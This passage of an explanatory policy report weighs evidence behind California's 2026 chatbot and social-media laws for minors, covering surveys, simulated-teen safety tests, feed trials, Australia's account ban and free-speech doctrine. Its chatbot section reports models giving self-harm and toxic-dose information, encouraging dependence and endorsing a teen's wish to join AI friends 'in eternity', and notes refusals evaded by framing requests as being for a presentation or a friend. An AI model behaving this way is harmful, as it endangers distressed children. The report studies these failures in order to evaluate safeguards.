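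The case for putting the burden on companies is that they control how their products work, earn money from them and hold most of the records, while children are poorly placed to judge the risk. The Senate analysis quotes an *MIT Technology Review* article describing AI companionship as a giant real-world experiment. To an advocate, waiting lets companies continue that experiment on children whose parents may not know about it.

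The case for putting the burden of proof on the state is that a family can usually stop using a product it dislikes but can't opt out of a law. Laws are also hard to remove. Legislators could repeal SB 1119 by an ordinary vote, but few would want to defend abolishing a law named after a boy who died. AB 1709 passed with no votes against it. Of the main 2026 laws, only the toy ban expires automatically. Companies that have already paid to comply may not push for repeal either, especially if the rules keep out smaller competitors.

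If California makes a mistake, other states could copy it. Padilla wants SB 1119 to become a national blueprint, and Steyer has urged legislators in every state to take up AB 1709. The advocates agree with Shekhovtsova that other states follow California, but they welcome it.

Delay can be hard to undo as well. Padilla said that California was acting to prevent a repeat of the social media disaster. By the time regulators confronted social media, they faced some of the world's richest companies and a generation's habits. California has also shown that it can revise its technology laws quickly. SB 1119 rewrote part of SB 243 within a year, although it mostly made the rules stricter, and a critic would want to see the state loosen a rule as quickly.

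The 2026 laws divide the burden of proof unevenly. SB 1119 requires companies to assess and reduce risks but lets them release a chatbot without prior approval. Under AB 1709, a platform can't keep its personalised feed for 15-year-olds even if it can show that the feed does them no harm, and the state doesn't have to show that removing the feed helped.

It would be reasonable to ask for more evidence as a rule becomes more burdensome and harder to reverse. A chatbot that refers a suicidal child to a helpline places almost no burden on anyone, even if the referral doesn't help. A permanent ban on a feature that millions of teenagers use, with no exception when parents approve, needs a stronger justification.

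## What do studies show about chatbots and young people?

Shekhovtsova and the child safety advocates disagree about who should have to produce evidence, and research on chatbots only partly supports each side. Researchers have repeatedly shown that chatbots can give dangerous replies to users who present themselves as distressed teenagers, but not whether using chatbots makes children more likely to harm themselves or feel lonely. They have hardly tested California's safeguards on minors.

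### How many young people confide in chatbots?

Most American teenagers use chatbots, but mainly to look things up and do schoolwork. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025, found that 64% used chatbots. More than half had used one for schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The margin of error is 3.3 percentage points.

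Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, from July 2025, reports a much higher figure for AI companions, 72%. Part of the gap comes from the survey's definition, which, according to a presentation by Michael Robb, covered chatting about your day, talking through feelings and role-playing with fictional characters. A teenager who once told ChatGPT about a bad day could therefore count as a companion user. But Pew asked about casual conversation too, so the definition probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

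A newer survey, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), falls in between. It covered 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, which is about a third of all the children surveyed. The polling firm SSRS recruited the children through parents on its survey panel, so those whose parents take little interest in surveys may be missing. Common Sense Media sponsored two of California's bills, but it publishes its questions and describes the limits of its data fairly.

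When children were asked whom they would turn to first about their feelings, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. The share choosing a chatbot was 16% among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10.

Children most often named ChatGPT as their main AI tool, followed by Google's products. No dedicated companion app is on the list of most-used tools. It is still uncertain whether SB 243 covers general-purpose assistants like ChatGPT.

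### What happens when researchers pose as teenagers?

Researchers usually test chatbot safety by posing as a troubled teenager and grading the chatbot's replies. This avoids exposing real children to potentially harmful replies and lets researchers test many products with the same problem.

*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) was a small early test that put six harmful proposals from fictional teenagers to each of ten therapy and companion chatbots. The chatbots endorsed about 19 of the 60 proposals. The two companions endorsed 58% of theirs, compared with 25% for the eight that acted as therapists. All ten responded at once to explicit talk of suicide or violence. But when a fictional depressed girl spoke of joining her AI friends "in eternity", three chatbots supported the idea.

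Other testers found similar weaknesses. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review in *npj Digital Medicine*, describes a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. The chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time, including information on toxic doses of common medicines. When it refused, the testers could often get an answer by saying that the question was for a presentation or a friend.

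Companies have replaced many of their models since 2025, and Zuromski and colleagues report that newer ones respond much better to a direct statement such as "I want to end it". In tests that grade suicide risk from low to high, chatbots do best when the risk is obviously low or obviously high. They still do worse when the risk is in between or the user only hints at it, as teenagers often do, sometimes perhaps over several messages.

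The largest test of current models, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026), used 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbot models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. Twelve clinicians helped design the test and wrote 106 scenarios from their experience treating adolescents. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the teenager. When a chatbot suggested outside help, the researchers continued the conversation in two versions, one in which the teenager agreed and one in which the teenager declined. They did the same when a chatbot refused a request, to see whether it would keep refusing under pressure. Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the replies against 22 safety criteria.

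The researchers ran every scenario twice, once without special instructions and once with a hidden instruction. The instruction told the chatbots that the user was 13 to 17 and directed them to explain that they were not human and to discourage emotional dependence. It cut the failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, and every model improved.

A chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, and most scenarios had several versions, so those percentages don't mean that four in ten conversations went wrong. The rates were lower within matched conversations. For example, when the teenager accepted outside help, chatbots without the instruction failed 19.9% of the time.

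The instruction worked much better for some problems than others, and several of them correspond to rules in SB 1119.

| What the chatbot should do | Failures without the instruction | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Keep out of romantic or sexual exchanges | 26% | 5% |
| Refuse to help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Respond to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

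When self-harm came up, chatbots still failed to respond properly about 75% of the time. Even with the instruction, they failed the criterion on mental health diagnosis, which SB 1119 also covers, in 60% of cases. Operators could probably come much closer to meeting the rules on romance and dependence by changing a model's instructions, but they will need to do more to detect when a teenager only hints at suicide.

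Although fewer replies failed the standard on emotional dependence, the share that only partly met it rose from 42% to 67%, leaving about 18% that met it fully.

The chatbots' saved reasoning suggests why some replies failed. In some cases it mentioned a warning sign but ruled out suggesting help because the teenager had already declined it. That is polite, but clinicians would want the chatbot to suggest help again. Chatbots without the instruction became about 12 percentage points more likely to give a mental health diagnosis when the simulated teenagers argued with a refusal.

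No teenagers took part in the test or checked whether the simulated messages sounded right. The grading model agreed with most of the clinicians on 91% of judgements, but most of those were about whether a criterion applied. Agreement on the quality of the replies was lower, at 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Mock and colleagues tested the underlying models rather than the finished apps, so an app with added protections for teenagers might do better. None of the 18 was a dedicated companion service.

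Companion apps may well do worse than general assistants. Zuromski and colleagues found that these apps tend to offer fewer crisis referrals and rarely offer any unless the user asks. In an October 2025 study of 25 consumer chatbots, *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, all ten general assistants had a policy on self-harm content, but only seven of the 15 companions did. Only nine of the 25 chatbots had any procedure for verifying age.

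Parents may miss a harmful chatbot reply if it sounds kind. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes simulated crises, including one with a suicidal teenage girl. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 asked her about suicide in their first replies, but GPT-5.5 still produced serious harm in 10 to 23% of trials and Claude in 8 to 12%. Gemini 3.1 Pro later described her wish to escape through suicide as a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions, without mentioning safety or where to find help.

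### Does using chatbots harm young people?

Tests like these show that a product has a fault. To estimate how much harm the fault causes, researchers would also need to know how often children get such replies, whether they act on them, and what they would have done without the chatbot.

Surveys give a rough idea of how often young people get harmful replies from chatbots. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Younger adolescents reported this more often than older ones. The figure is hard to reconcile with Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, in which only 17% of children who used chatbots had ever seen anything from one that "wasn't OK" or wasn't meant for their age. The two surveys used different questions and age groups.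 Neither survey's answers could be checked against the conversations, and a teenager may describe a clumsy reply as encouragement.

In the same Common Sense Media survey, children who used AI more were also lonelier. Among daily users, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Average happiness differed less, at 7.9 out of 10 for daily users and 8.5 for children who never used AI. Common Sense Media cautions that a single survey can't show whether AI use makes children lonely or lonely children use more AI.

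The 2026 review describes some evidence for the second explanation, a large longitudinal study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI. A study of Character.AI users gives some support to the first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users spent less time with other people. Both explanations could be true, since an unhappy teenager could turn to a chatbot and then see less of her friends.

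The Character.AI result is weaker than you would expect from a year-long study. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, only 439 answered the second. The researchers applied a statistical correction for those who dropped out, but no correction can fully make up for losing almost two-thirds of a sample. They also recruited users of the service in general, not specifically teenagers, and did not assign them to use it, so a divorce or a lost job could have made some of them both unhappier and keener on their chatbot.

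Randomised trials deal with this problem by assigning people to groups by chance. The best known is a 2025 trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes its design. The participants, all adults, talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and the researchers varied the topic and whether people used text or voice. According to the review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, heavy or emotionally expressive use was associated with more loneliness and reliance on the chatbot, while some other patterns of use brought short-term relief.

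Everyone in that trial used a chatbot, so it can compare kinds of use but can't show whether people would have been better off without one. Participants also chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. As in a survey, the link between heavy use and loneliness could therefore exist because lonely people talked for longer.

A smaller trial did include people who used no chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some people to talk to the companion app Replika and others to play word games, every day for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect on loneliness or social health. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. These results offer some reassurance about typical users over a short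 period. But a trial of 183 people is far too small to detect a rare harm such as suicide, and some teenagers' attachments to a chatbot last much longer than three weeks.

No randomised trial of this kind on minors appears to exist. Zuromski and colleagues also found no prospective studies, which follow people over time, on how chatbots affect young people's suicide risk or willingness to seek help. Critics are right that nobody has shown that chatbots raise the suicide rate among children, but their safety for children is also unproven.

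### Young people with no one else to talk to

The evidence that chatbots help some children comes mostly from what users report about themselves.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyses Reddit posts about teenagers and companion chatbots. Posters valued having a confidant in the middle of the night, when asking another person felt impossible. They used chatbots to rehearse relationships and explore their identity, and some felt that age limits took away something that helped them cope. The posts also describe dependence on chatbots and chatbots taking the place of friends. People who post about their chatbots are likely to have stronger feelings about them, positive or negative, than most users.

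Young people also use Character.AI for comfort, fun and working out who they are, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026). Character.AI has banned open-ended chats with minors since 25 November 2025, but minors can easily evade the ban by giving a false age. Studies of teenagers on the service therefore describe an experience the company no longer intends to offer them, though some teenagers still have it.

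Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which 3% of students who used an AI companion reported that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. If that were true of teenagers, a badly designed restriction could lead to deaths. But the students were all 18 or older, and none of them can know what they would have done without the chatbot. If that uncertainty is a reason to discount their reports, it is equally a reason to be careful with teenagers' reports that a chatbot encouraged them to harm themselves.

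Zuromski and colleagues worry that a sympathetic chatbot may persuade a suicidal teenager that she already has enough support, so that she puts off telling a parent or doctor. No study of young people has examined whether this happens. All four authors work for Crisis Text Line, a service that connects people in distress with human counsellors, so they may prefer human help. They still acknowledge that the evidence for services like their own is weak, since these services reduce short-term distress but have not clearly reduced suicidal thoughts.

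### Which of California's safeguards have been tested?

Most of California's safeguards have apparently not been tested in trials on minors, so the state could not have relied on such trials when it required them.

| Safeguard | Tested on minors? | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that the chatbot is not human | Only on written examples, not in live chats | An experiment with adults in live chats |
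| Reminders to take a break | Apparently not | None |
| One-hour sessions and a two-hour daily limit | Apparently not | None |
| Crisis referrals | Not for whether minors use them | Interviews with adults |
| Limits on romance and emotional reliance | Only on written examples of an emotional style | Tests with simulated teenagers |

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) comes closest to testing the "not human" message on minors. In this online experiment, 284 children aged 11 to 15 saw two short conversations, both written by GPT-4.5, about a student whose classmates had ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot said it cared and promised always to be there. In the other, it gave similar advice in a neutral tone and pointed out that AI has no feelings.

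The children felt less close to the neutral chatbot, rating it 2.8 out of 5 for emotional closeness against 3.6 for the affectionate one. They also thought it less human and trusted it slightly less. They rated it a little less helpful, but that difference could have been due to chance. This is fairly encouraging for SB 1119's rules on attachment, because a chatbot could apparently be somewhat less affectionate and still be useful.

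But the neutral chatbot differed in its whole manner, so the experiment can't show what a notice would do if the chatbot stayed just as affectionate. The children also spent only a few minutes reading about somebody else's problem, not months confiding in a companion. Of the children, 67% preferred the affectionate chatbot and 14% the neutral one. Those who preferred the affectionate one had poorer family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the neutral one. The children SB 1119 is most meant to protect from attachment may therefore miss the affection most.

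A notice that a chatbot is AI made no difference by itself to adults in live chats. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a political issue with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. The conversation moved their opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Nor did the label make people feel less warmly towards the chatbot. This is probably because at least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to AI.

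When the researchers also disclosed what the chatbot was trying to do and how, its persuasive effect fell by half, to 6.3 points. California's AI notices disclose only that the chatbot is an AI. A notice that a companion app earns money by keeping users talking might do more, although the experiment tested political persuasion, which is very different from friendship, and included no minors.

Reminders that a chatbot isn't human could even backfire. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in a February 2026 opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them. They argue that reminding lonely users of this could make them feel lonelier. They also fear that a suicidal user might want to leave this world to join the chatbot,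 an idea that appeared in one young person's final message. Their argument draws on studies of people attached to chatbots rather than a trial of reminders, so it shows that the risk is plausible but doesn't establish that it is common.

If they are right that timing matters, SB 1119's vague requirement to send reminders "periodically" has an advantage over SB 243's fixed three-hour interval. An operator could hold back a reminder while a teenager is in distress, but it could also use that freedom to send hardly any.

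There is even less evidence for break reminders and time limits. Some teenagers reportedly spend up to seven hours a day on Character.AI, and 42% of the children who use AI daily told Common Sense Media that they would find it hard to stop for a month. These figures suggest that some children could do with a limit, but not that a two-hour limit would improve their sleep or friendships.

Researchers have often tested whether chatbots offer crisis referrals. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 39% of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI had received information about where to find mental health support. The share was 48% among those who often or sometimes felt lonely. The overall figure is not necessarily a poor result, because many of the children may have been discussing minor problems, such as homework.

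Zuromski and colleagues found that no research has examined whether young people use chatbots' crisis referrals. In a study of adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis, none reported calling the crisis line the chatbot suggested, and some found the suggestion upsetting. Companies could check how many users tap a crisis link, but outside researchers have no access to those records. The reports required by SB 243 won't establish whether young people use the referrals either.

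Zuromski and colleagues recommend studying mid-conversation transfers to a human counsellor, similar to SB 1119's direct connection to 988, because they require less effort from someone in distress. These transfers have not been tested with chatbots. Gently pressing a teenager who refuses help has shown promise elsewhere in suicide prevention, but it is also untested with chatbots, and the models in the SAFE-Teen test sometimes didn't do it.

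Alerts to parents, the law's other option, could bring help sooner than a phone number. They could also make teenagers less open, since many already keep quiet about self-harm because they fear a professional will tell their parents. Researchers have not yet worked out how a chatbot could recognise homes where an alert would endanger a child, but SB 1119 relies on operators to identify them.

Reason Foundation prefers disclosure and crisis protocols to design mandates. These lighter duties probably burden users less than a time limit does, but trials on minors have not shown that they work any better, so the child-safety case for preferring them is uncertain.

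## What do studies show about personalised feeds and age limits?

AB 1709 is based on the assumption that under-16s will be better off without personalised feeds and autoplay. Researchers have tested part of that assumption on adults. They spent less time on Facebook and Instagram without ranking, but a trial on X found no change in wellbeing. No published trial appears to have removed ranking for children. Australia has gone further than California by banning accounts for under-16s, but the published results cover only the ban's first three months, when many children still had their accounts.

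### Feeds without ranking

The best-known trial took place during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to switch some consenting adult users of Facebook and Instagram from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one, and reported the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. Over three months, these users spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active on them. Advocates are therefore right that ranking keeps people on a platform longer, at least among adults.

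The chronological feed also showed people more political posts and more untrustworthy posts on both platforms. On Facebook, though, it showed them fewer uncivil posts, and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Ranking can hide bad material as well as promote it, so a platform that stops ranking posts for 15-year-olds may need another way to keep untrustworthy ones out of sight.

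Guess and colleagues studied an election, and the outcomes they report are mostly political. Polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly. The trial can't show whether anyone slept better or felt less anxious.

A second trial did measure wellbeing. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or a chronological feed in the summer of 2023. They ran the trial without the company's help, and 4,965 people completed it after about seven weeks.

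Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ. That is a modest rise, enough to move someone in the middle of 100 users, ordered by engagement, up about six places. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one, which is closer to what AB 1709 requires, lowered engagement by only 0.06 standard deviations, and that could have been chance. Neither switch had a significant effect on wellbeing. About 15% of participants did not report keeping to their assigned feed most of the time, so the true effects may be somewhat larger.

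Past recommendations may explain why turning the ranking off had less effect than turning it on. Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative political activists, and that they kept following them after the ranking was turned off. Under AB 1709, a 15-year-old who followed dozens of fitness influencers because a platform recommended them will still see their posts in January 2027, while a child who opens a first account after that will start without any follows that came from such recommendations.

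Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, described a much larger effect at an Australian press briefing on 10 September 2026, the day Newsom signed AB 1709. He said that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). The 50% figure is an upper limit from an executive arguing against a proposed law, not the result of a published study. It can't be compared directly with the X result, because Gauthier and colleagues measured engagement by asking people about their use.

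Mosseri's warning is also an argument for regulation. He said people on a chronological feed "spend a lot less time on the platform", a remark Schoon (2026) found telling in *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*. Constantin points out that Australian legislators regard that time as the harm.

The fall in satisfaction is a better objection. Mosseri says that companies and publishers fill a chronological feed and crowd out friends' posts. Constantin replies that they post so much because Instagram's ranking rewarded them for it, but they may keep posting as much without it. A teenager can unfollow brands. If her feed is still dull, she might go to bed earlier or open another app.

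### Autoplay and notifications

The evidence on autoplay and notifications is less direct, because the two feed trials did not study them. One clue comes from a randomised trial of Wellspent, an app that interrupts people with a full-screen reminder after a time they choose, such as ten minutes on Instagram. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* reports that the app cut social media use by about 29 minutes a day.

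A ban on autoplay also creates a pause, because the viewer has to start the next video. But Wellspent's users wanted the help and set their own interval, while a teenager who never asked to be interrupted may just tap the next video.

The 2026 review *Social Media and Adolescent Mental Health* cites findings that people sleep and feel better when they use social media less at bedtime. These findings are most relevant to SB 976's limits on overnight notifications and access, which the courts have blocked. AB 1709 doesn't restrict notifications.

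### How strong is the link with mental health?

Teenagers who use social media more tend to have slightly worse mental health. Reviews that pool earlier reviews have found only small associations, according to *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026). Researchers usually call a correlation of about 0.1 small. At that size, differences in social media use would be associated with about 1% of the variation in mental health between teenagers.

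Even that 1% might not be an effect of social media. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as largely correlational and the associations as often weak. It adds that they vary with the child, the content and how the child uses the platform. As with chatbots, unhappy teenagers may turn to social media more, rather than becoming unhappy because of it.

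A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a minority. Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026), in *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, conclude that the evidence does not support judging risk by screen time alone. They think the danger depends more on a teenager's vulnerability, compulsive use, and exposure to harmful or algorithmically amplified content. If they are right, California has a better reason to regulate feeds than to limit everyone's total time online.

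People who think social media does real damage can point to experiments in which participants cut down on it. *Social Media and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a trial by Hunt and colleagues in which participants limited social media to about 30 minutes a day for three weeks. They became less lonely and less depressed than people who used it as usual. In another experiment, people who gave up Facebook for a while reported greater life satisfaction, and heavy users benefited most.

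These experiments are stronger evidence of cause than surveys, but they don't show what AB 1709 would do. People who cut down know they have, and may report feeling better because they expect to. Many of the trials were short and few included anyone under 18, according to *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health*, the plan for a new trial in young people. *Social Media and Adolescent Mental Health* also calls for trials that focus on adolescents and follow them for longer.

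Most trials also change the habits of one person at a time. A teenager who cuts down alone may miss the jokes and plans her friends share online, whereas a law affects her friends too. The new trial will therefore assign whole peer groups to reduce their screen use or not. Its results may be more relevant to a state law, but it will target several screen habits at once, so it won't isolate the effect of a personalised feed.

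Some researchers distinguish between watching social media and taking part in it. *Causal effects of social media use* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked people who used social media for at least two hours a day to cut down for two weeks. They mainly wanted participants to spend less time watching without interacting. They expected posting and talking to others to improve wellbeing by providing social support.

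AB 1709 follows this distinction fairly closely, because it removes recommended videos and leaves messages and posting alone. That makes the bill easier to defend than a limit on all use. But the distinction is only a rough guide, since a teenager can learn drawing from recommended videos and receive abuse in a private message.

Neither side in this dispute has decisive evidence. The reviews by Lim and colleagues and in *Social Media and Adolescent Mental Health* are both narrative reviews, which summarise and interpret studies without a formula for combining the results. Steyer's comparison of social media with cigarettes implies far more certainty than these findings support, as does any claim that the products are harmless.

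### What has Australia's ban done so far?

Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Companies that don't comply can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalties. Account removals could affect about 1,194,000 young people, according to *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People*, a plan for one of several studies of the ban.

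The main official results come from *Early days, early insights* (2026), a survey by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. The regulator questioned 803 children aged 10 to 15, and a parent of each, just before the ban and again in March and April 2026.

| Measure | Before the ban | About three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
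| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Children who thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who thought those without social media were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |

The share of children with an account fell by about a fifth, but use barely fell. The difference was clearest on YouTube, where the share of children with their own account fell from 33.2% to 23.3% but the share who used the platform did not fall significantly. Children can watch YouTube without logging in, or use a parent's or sibling's account.

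Many children kept their accounts without having to get around an age check. When explaining why they still had accounts, 50.2% said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said it had wrongly estimated their age. Some 37.1% had listed their age as 16 or over. Using a VPN, which can make a user appear to be in another country, was less common.

Iorio (2026), in *To protect kids online, don’t ban them from social media. Regulate design*, cites a higher figure from the same regulator: seven in ten under-16s still had accounts months after the ban began. The two figures would be compatible if Iorio's covers only children who had accounts before the ban, while the survey's 42.1% includes those who never had one.

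An independent study supports the regulator's finding that the ban had changed little. Barnes and colleagues followed up 408 adolescents about three months after the ban began, and more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. Between 15% and 19% reported using a fake account. The researchers recruited partly through advertisements and mailing lists, so their participants may not be typical of Australian teenagers.

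The researchers also compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over. The two groups should be alike in most other ways, so an effective ban should produce a sudden difference in use at 16. They found no clear difference, but they had planned the sample to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

In the raw figures, daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. The ban may have held back use that would otherwise have grown, or the age groups may have differed for reasons unrelated to the law.

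The regulator also found no measurable change in children's sleep quality, self-esteem, wellbeing or psychological distress after three months. Of the children asked, 65.4% said the ban had not affected them, 19.9% reported a negative impact and 11.5% a positive one. Before the ban began, 43.8% had expected to be worse off.

This is weak evidence that removing accounts does nothing for children, because the share with an account fell by only about ten percentage points. Even if every child in that ten per cent had improved by 0.3 standard deviations, the average for all children would have risen by only 0.03, far too little for a survey of 803 to detect. The first survey also took place at the end of the Australian school year and the second in the middle of a term, which may be why children reported doing more homework.

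Children used messaging services and online games more often, and the share using Pinterest, which the regulator did not class as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Parents were more often unaware of their child's social media use, but only if the child was a girl or aged 10 to 12. A child who has to hide an account may be less likely to mention a frightening message, though the survey did not test this.

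The regulator has an interest in how these findings are presented, because it blames platforms for poor age checks and is itself responsible for making them comply. But Stanford University researchers helped design the evaluation and reviewed the report, and Barnes and colleagues also found the platforms' age checks inadequate.

In *California's Terrible, No Good, Very Bad Social Media Ban*, a May 2026 appeal against the original AB 1709, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that Australia's experience had already proved critics right. It pointed to adults whom platforms had wrongly locked out, spikes in VPN use and small platforms that had closed. The regulator's survey gives little evidence that most children relied on VPNs, but it covered only children and their parents, so it can't show whether the other complaints are justified.

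Some researchers doubt that a minimum age is enough by itself. In the University of New South Wales news release *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health*, Gilbert (2026) says that parents, schools and the age of first use may matter as much as restricting access. Bilston and colleagues at the university tested the ban's assumptions by studying a group of Australian adolescents. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Most young Australians intended to continue using social media*, the education researcher María del Mar Sánchez Vera welcomes the study but warns that its sample was relatively small, urban and affluent.

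Better data are coming. The regulator scheduled a survey for November and December 2026, a year into the ban, and Barnes and colleagues planned their own for December. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that will question young people in four rounds. California signed AB 1709 a few months before the one-year surveys, so Shekhovtsova's complaint about timing has some merit, though it would have had more if the state had kept the account ban.

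### Why a ban on accounts is an imperfect guide to AB 1709

Australia and California restrict almost opposite things for children. An Australian 15-year-old without an account can watch public videos but can't post or send messages in her own name. California's AB 1709 lets a child of the same age post and send messages but removes recommended videos. One Australian teenager told the regulator about missing out on group chats about sports and school assignments. A Californian should keep those chats unless the platform excludes under-16s altogether.

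The two laws may therefore have different benefits and drawbacks even if both work as intended. The feed might still be harmful even if Australian children are no happier after a year, because many of them will have kept watching it. Any increase in their happiness could come from fewer cruel messages, which AB 1709 does little to prevent.

Iorio argues that account bans are worse than design rules because a child who gets round a ban returns to a platform with all its harmful features. This argument is strong for design rules that protect everyone, but weaker for AB 1709, which children can also evade by giving a false age, as many did in Australia.

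Californian children may have less reason to lie about their age, since they would lose only the recommendations by telling the truth, not contact with their friends. Or they may lie just as often, because the feed is what they enjoy most. The Australian results can't show which is more likely.

An account ban can also change what children think is normal. Three months into Australia's ban, fewer children there believed that everyone their age was on social media, and one told the regulator that the ban had taken the pressure off. AB 1709 probably won't relieve that pressure, because it lets whole classes of 14-year-olds stay on Instagram.

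A closer comparison may soon come from Australia. *Australian government moves ahead with algorithm opt-out legislation* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the bill on prompting users to switch ranking off advanced further in the Senate in November. But as Stanciuc notes, an opt-out depends on people finding it. X already let its users choose in 2023, and 76% of participants in the trial by Gauthier and colleagues were on the ranked feed, the default. The same feed could also have different effects on Australians who choose to switch and on Californian under-16s, who will have no choice.

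## Do the laws burden speech, privacy and parents' choices?

Even if feeds and chatbots harm children, as California claims, its laws could still restrict speech, expose users' data or overrule sensible parents. On speech, judges have so far let the state enforce SB 976's rule on personalised feeds. Parents can waive that rule but not AB 1709, on which no judge appears to have ruled by early December 2026. The risk to privacy will depend largely on how often services need more evidence of a user's age than a number typed into a phone.

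### How much evidence a court wants

The US First Amendment limits how far governments, including California's, can restrict speech. When someone challenges a law under it, the court chooses one of three standards, and that choice often decides the case. The table gives the middle standard as EPIC (2026) explained it in its June letter on AB 1709.

| Standard | When it applies | What the law needs |
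|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The law doesn't restrict speech | A plausible reason |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law burdens speech, but not because of its content | An important aim unrelated to suppressing speech, and no substantially greater burden on speech than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | The law restricts speech because of its content | A compelling aim, and no less restrictive way to achieve it |

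The legal weight of Shekhovtsova's complaint about missing data depends on the standard of review. Under rational basis review, legislators may act on a reasonable guess. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state must show that the harm is "real, not merely conjectural", as the Supreme Court put it in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), but legislators have some room to predict a law's effects. Under strict scrutiny, uncertainty about the evidence counts against the state.

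California lost a case this way in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The state had banned the sale of violent video games to minors, relying on psychologists who linked such games to aggression. The Supreme Court struck the law down 7–2, finding that the studies showed correlation at best, and only small effects. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The majority held that ambiguous proof was not enough because the state bore the risk of uncertainty.

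Much of the research on social media has the same weaknesses, since it largely reports small correlations. California would probably struggle to defend AB 1709 under strict scrutiny. But the state can argue for a lower standard because AB 1709 restricts how posts are ranked regardless of their content, whereas the games law singled out violent content.

A more recent case helps California defend age checks. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires websites to verify users' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The six justices in the majority applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted that adults would have to prove their age.

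The ruling in the Texas case depended on the material being something minors have no constitutional right to see. Texas could therefore block their access, and the burden on adults was incidental. But most of what a 15-year-old sees on Instagram is lawful for her to read. Even EPIC, which supports regulating feeds, stresses that minors' speech rights are nearly as broad as adults'. The Texas case makes age checks easier to defend, but it doesn't settle whether California may require them for ordinary social media.

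### Is a personalised feed speech?

If choosing posts by algorithm isn't speech, California needs very little evidence to restrict it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that platforms express themselves when they remove or demote posts under their own standards, but it left open whether a feed that responds only to a user's behaviour is also expression.

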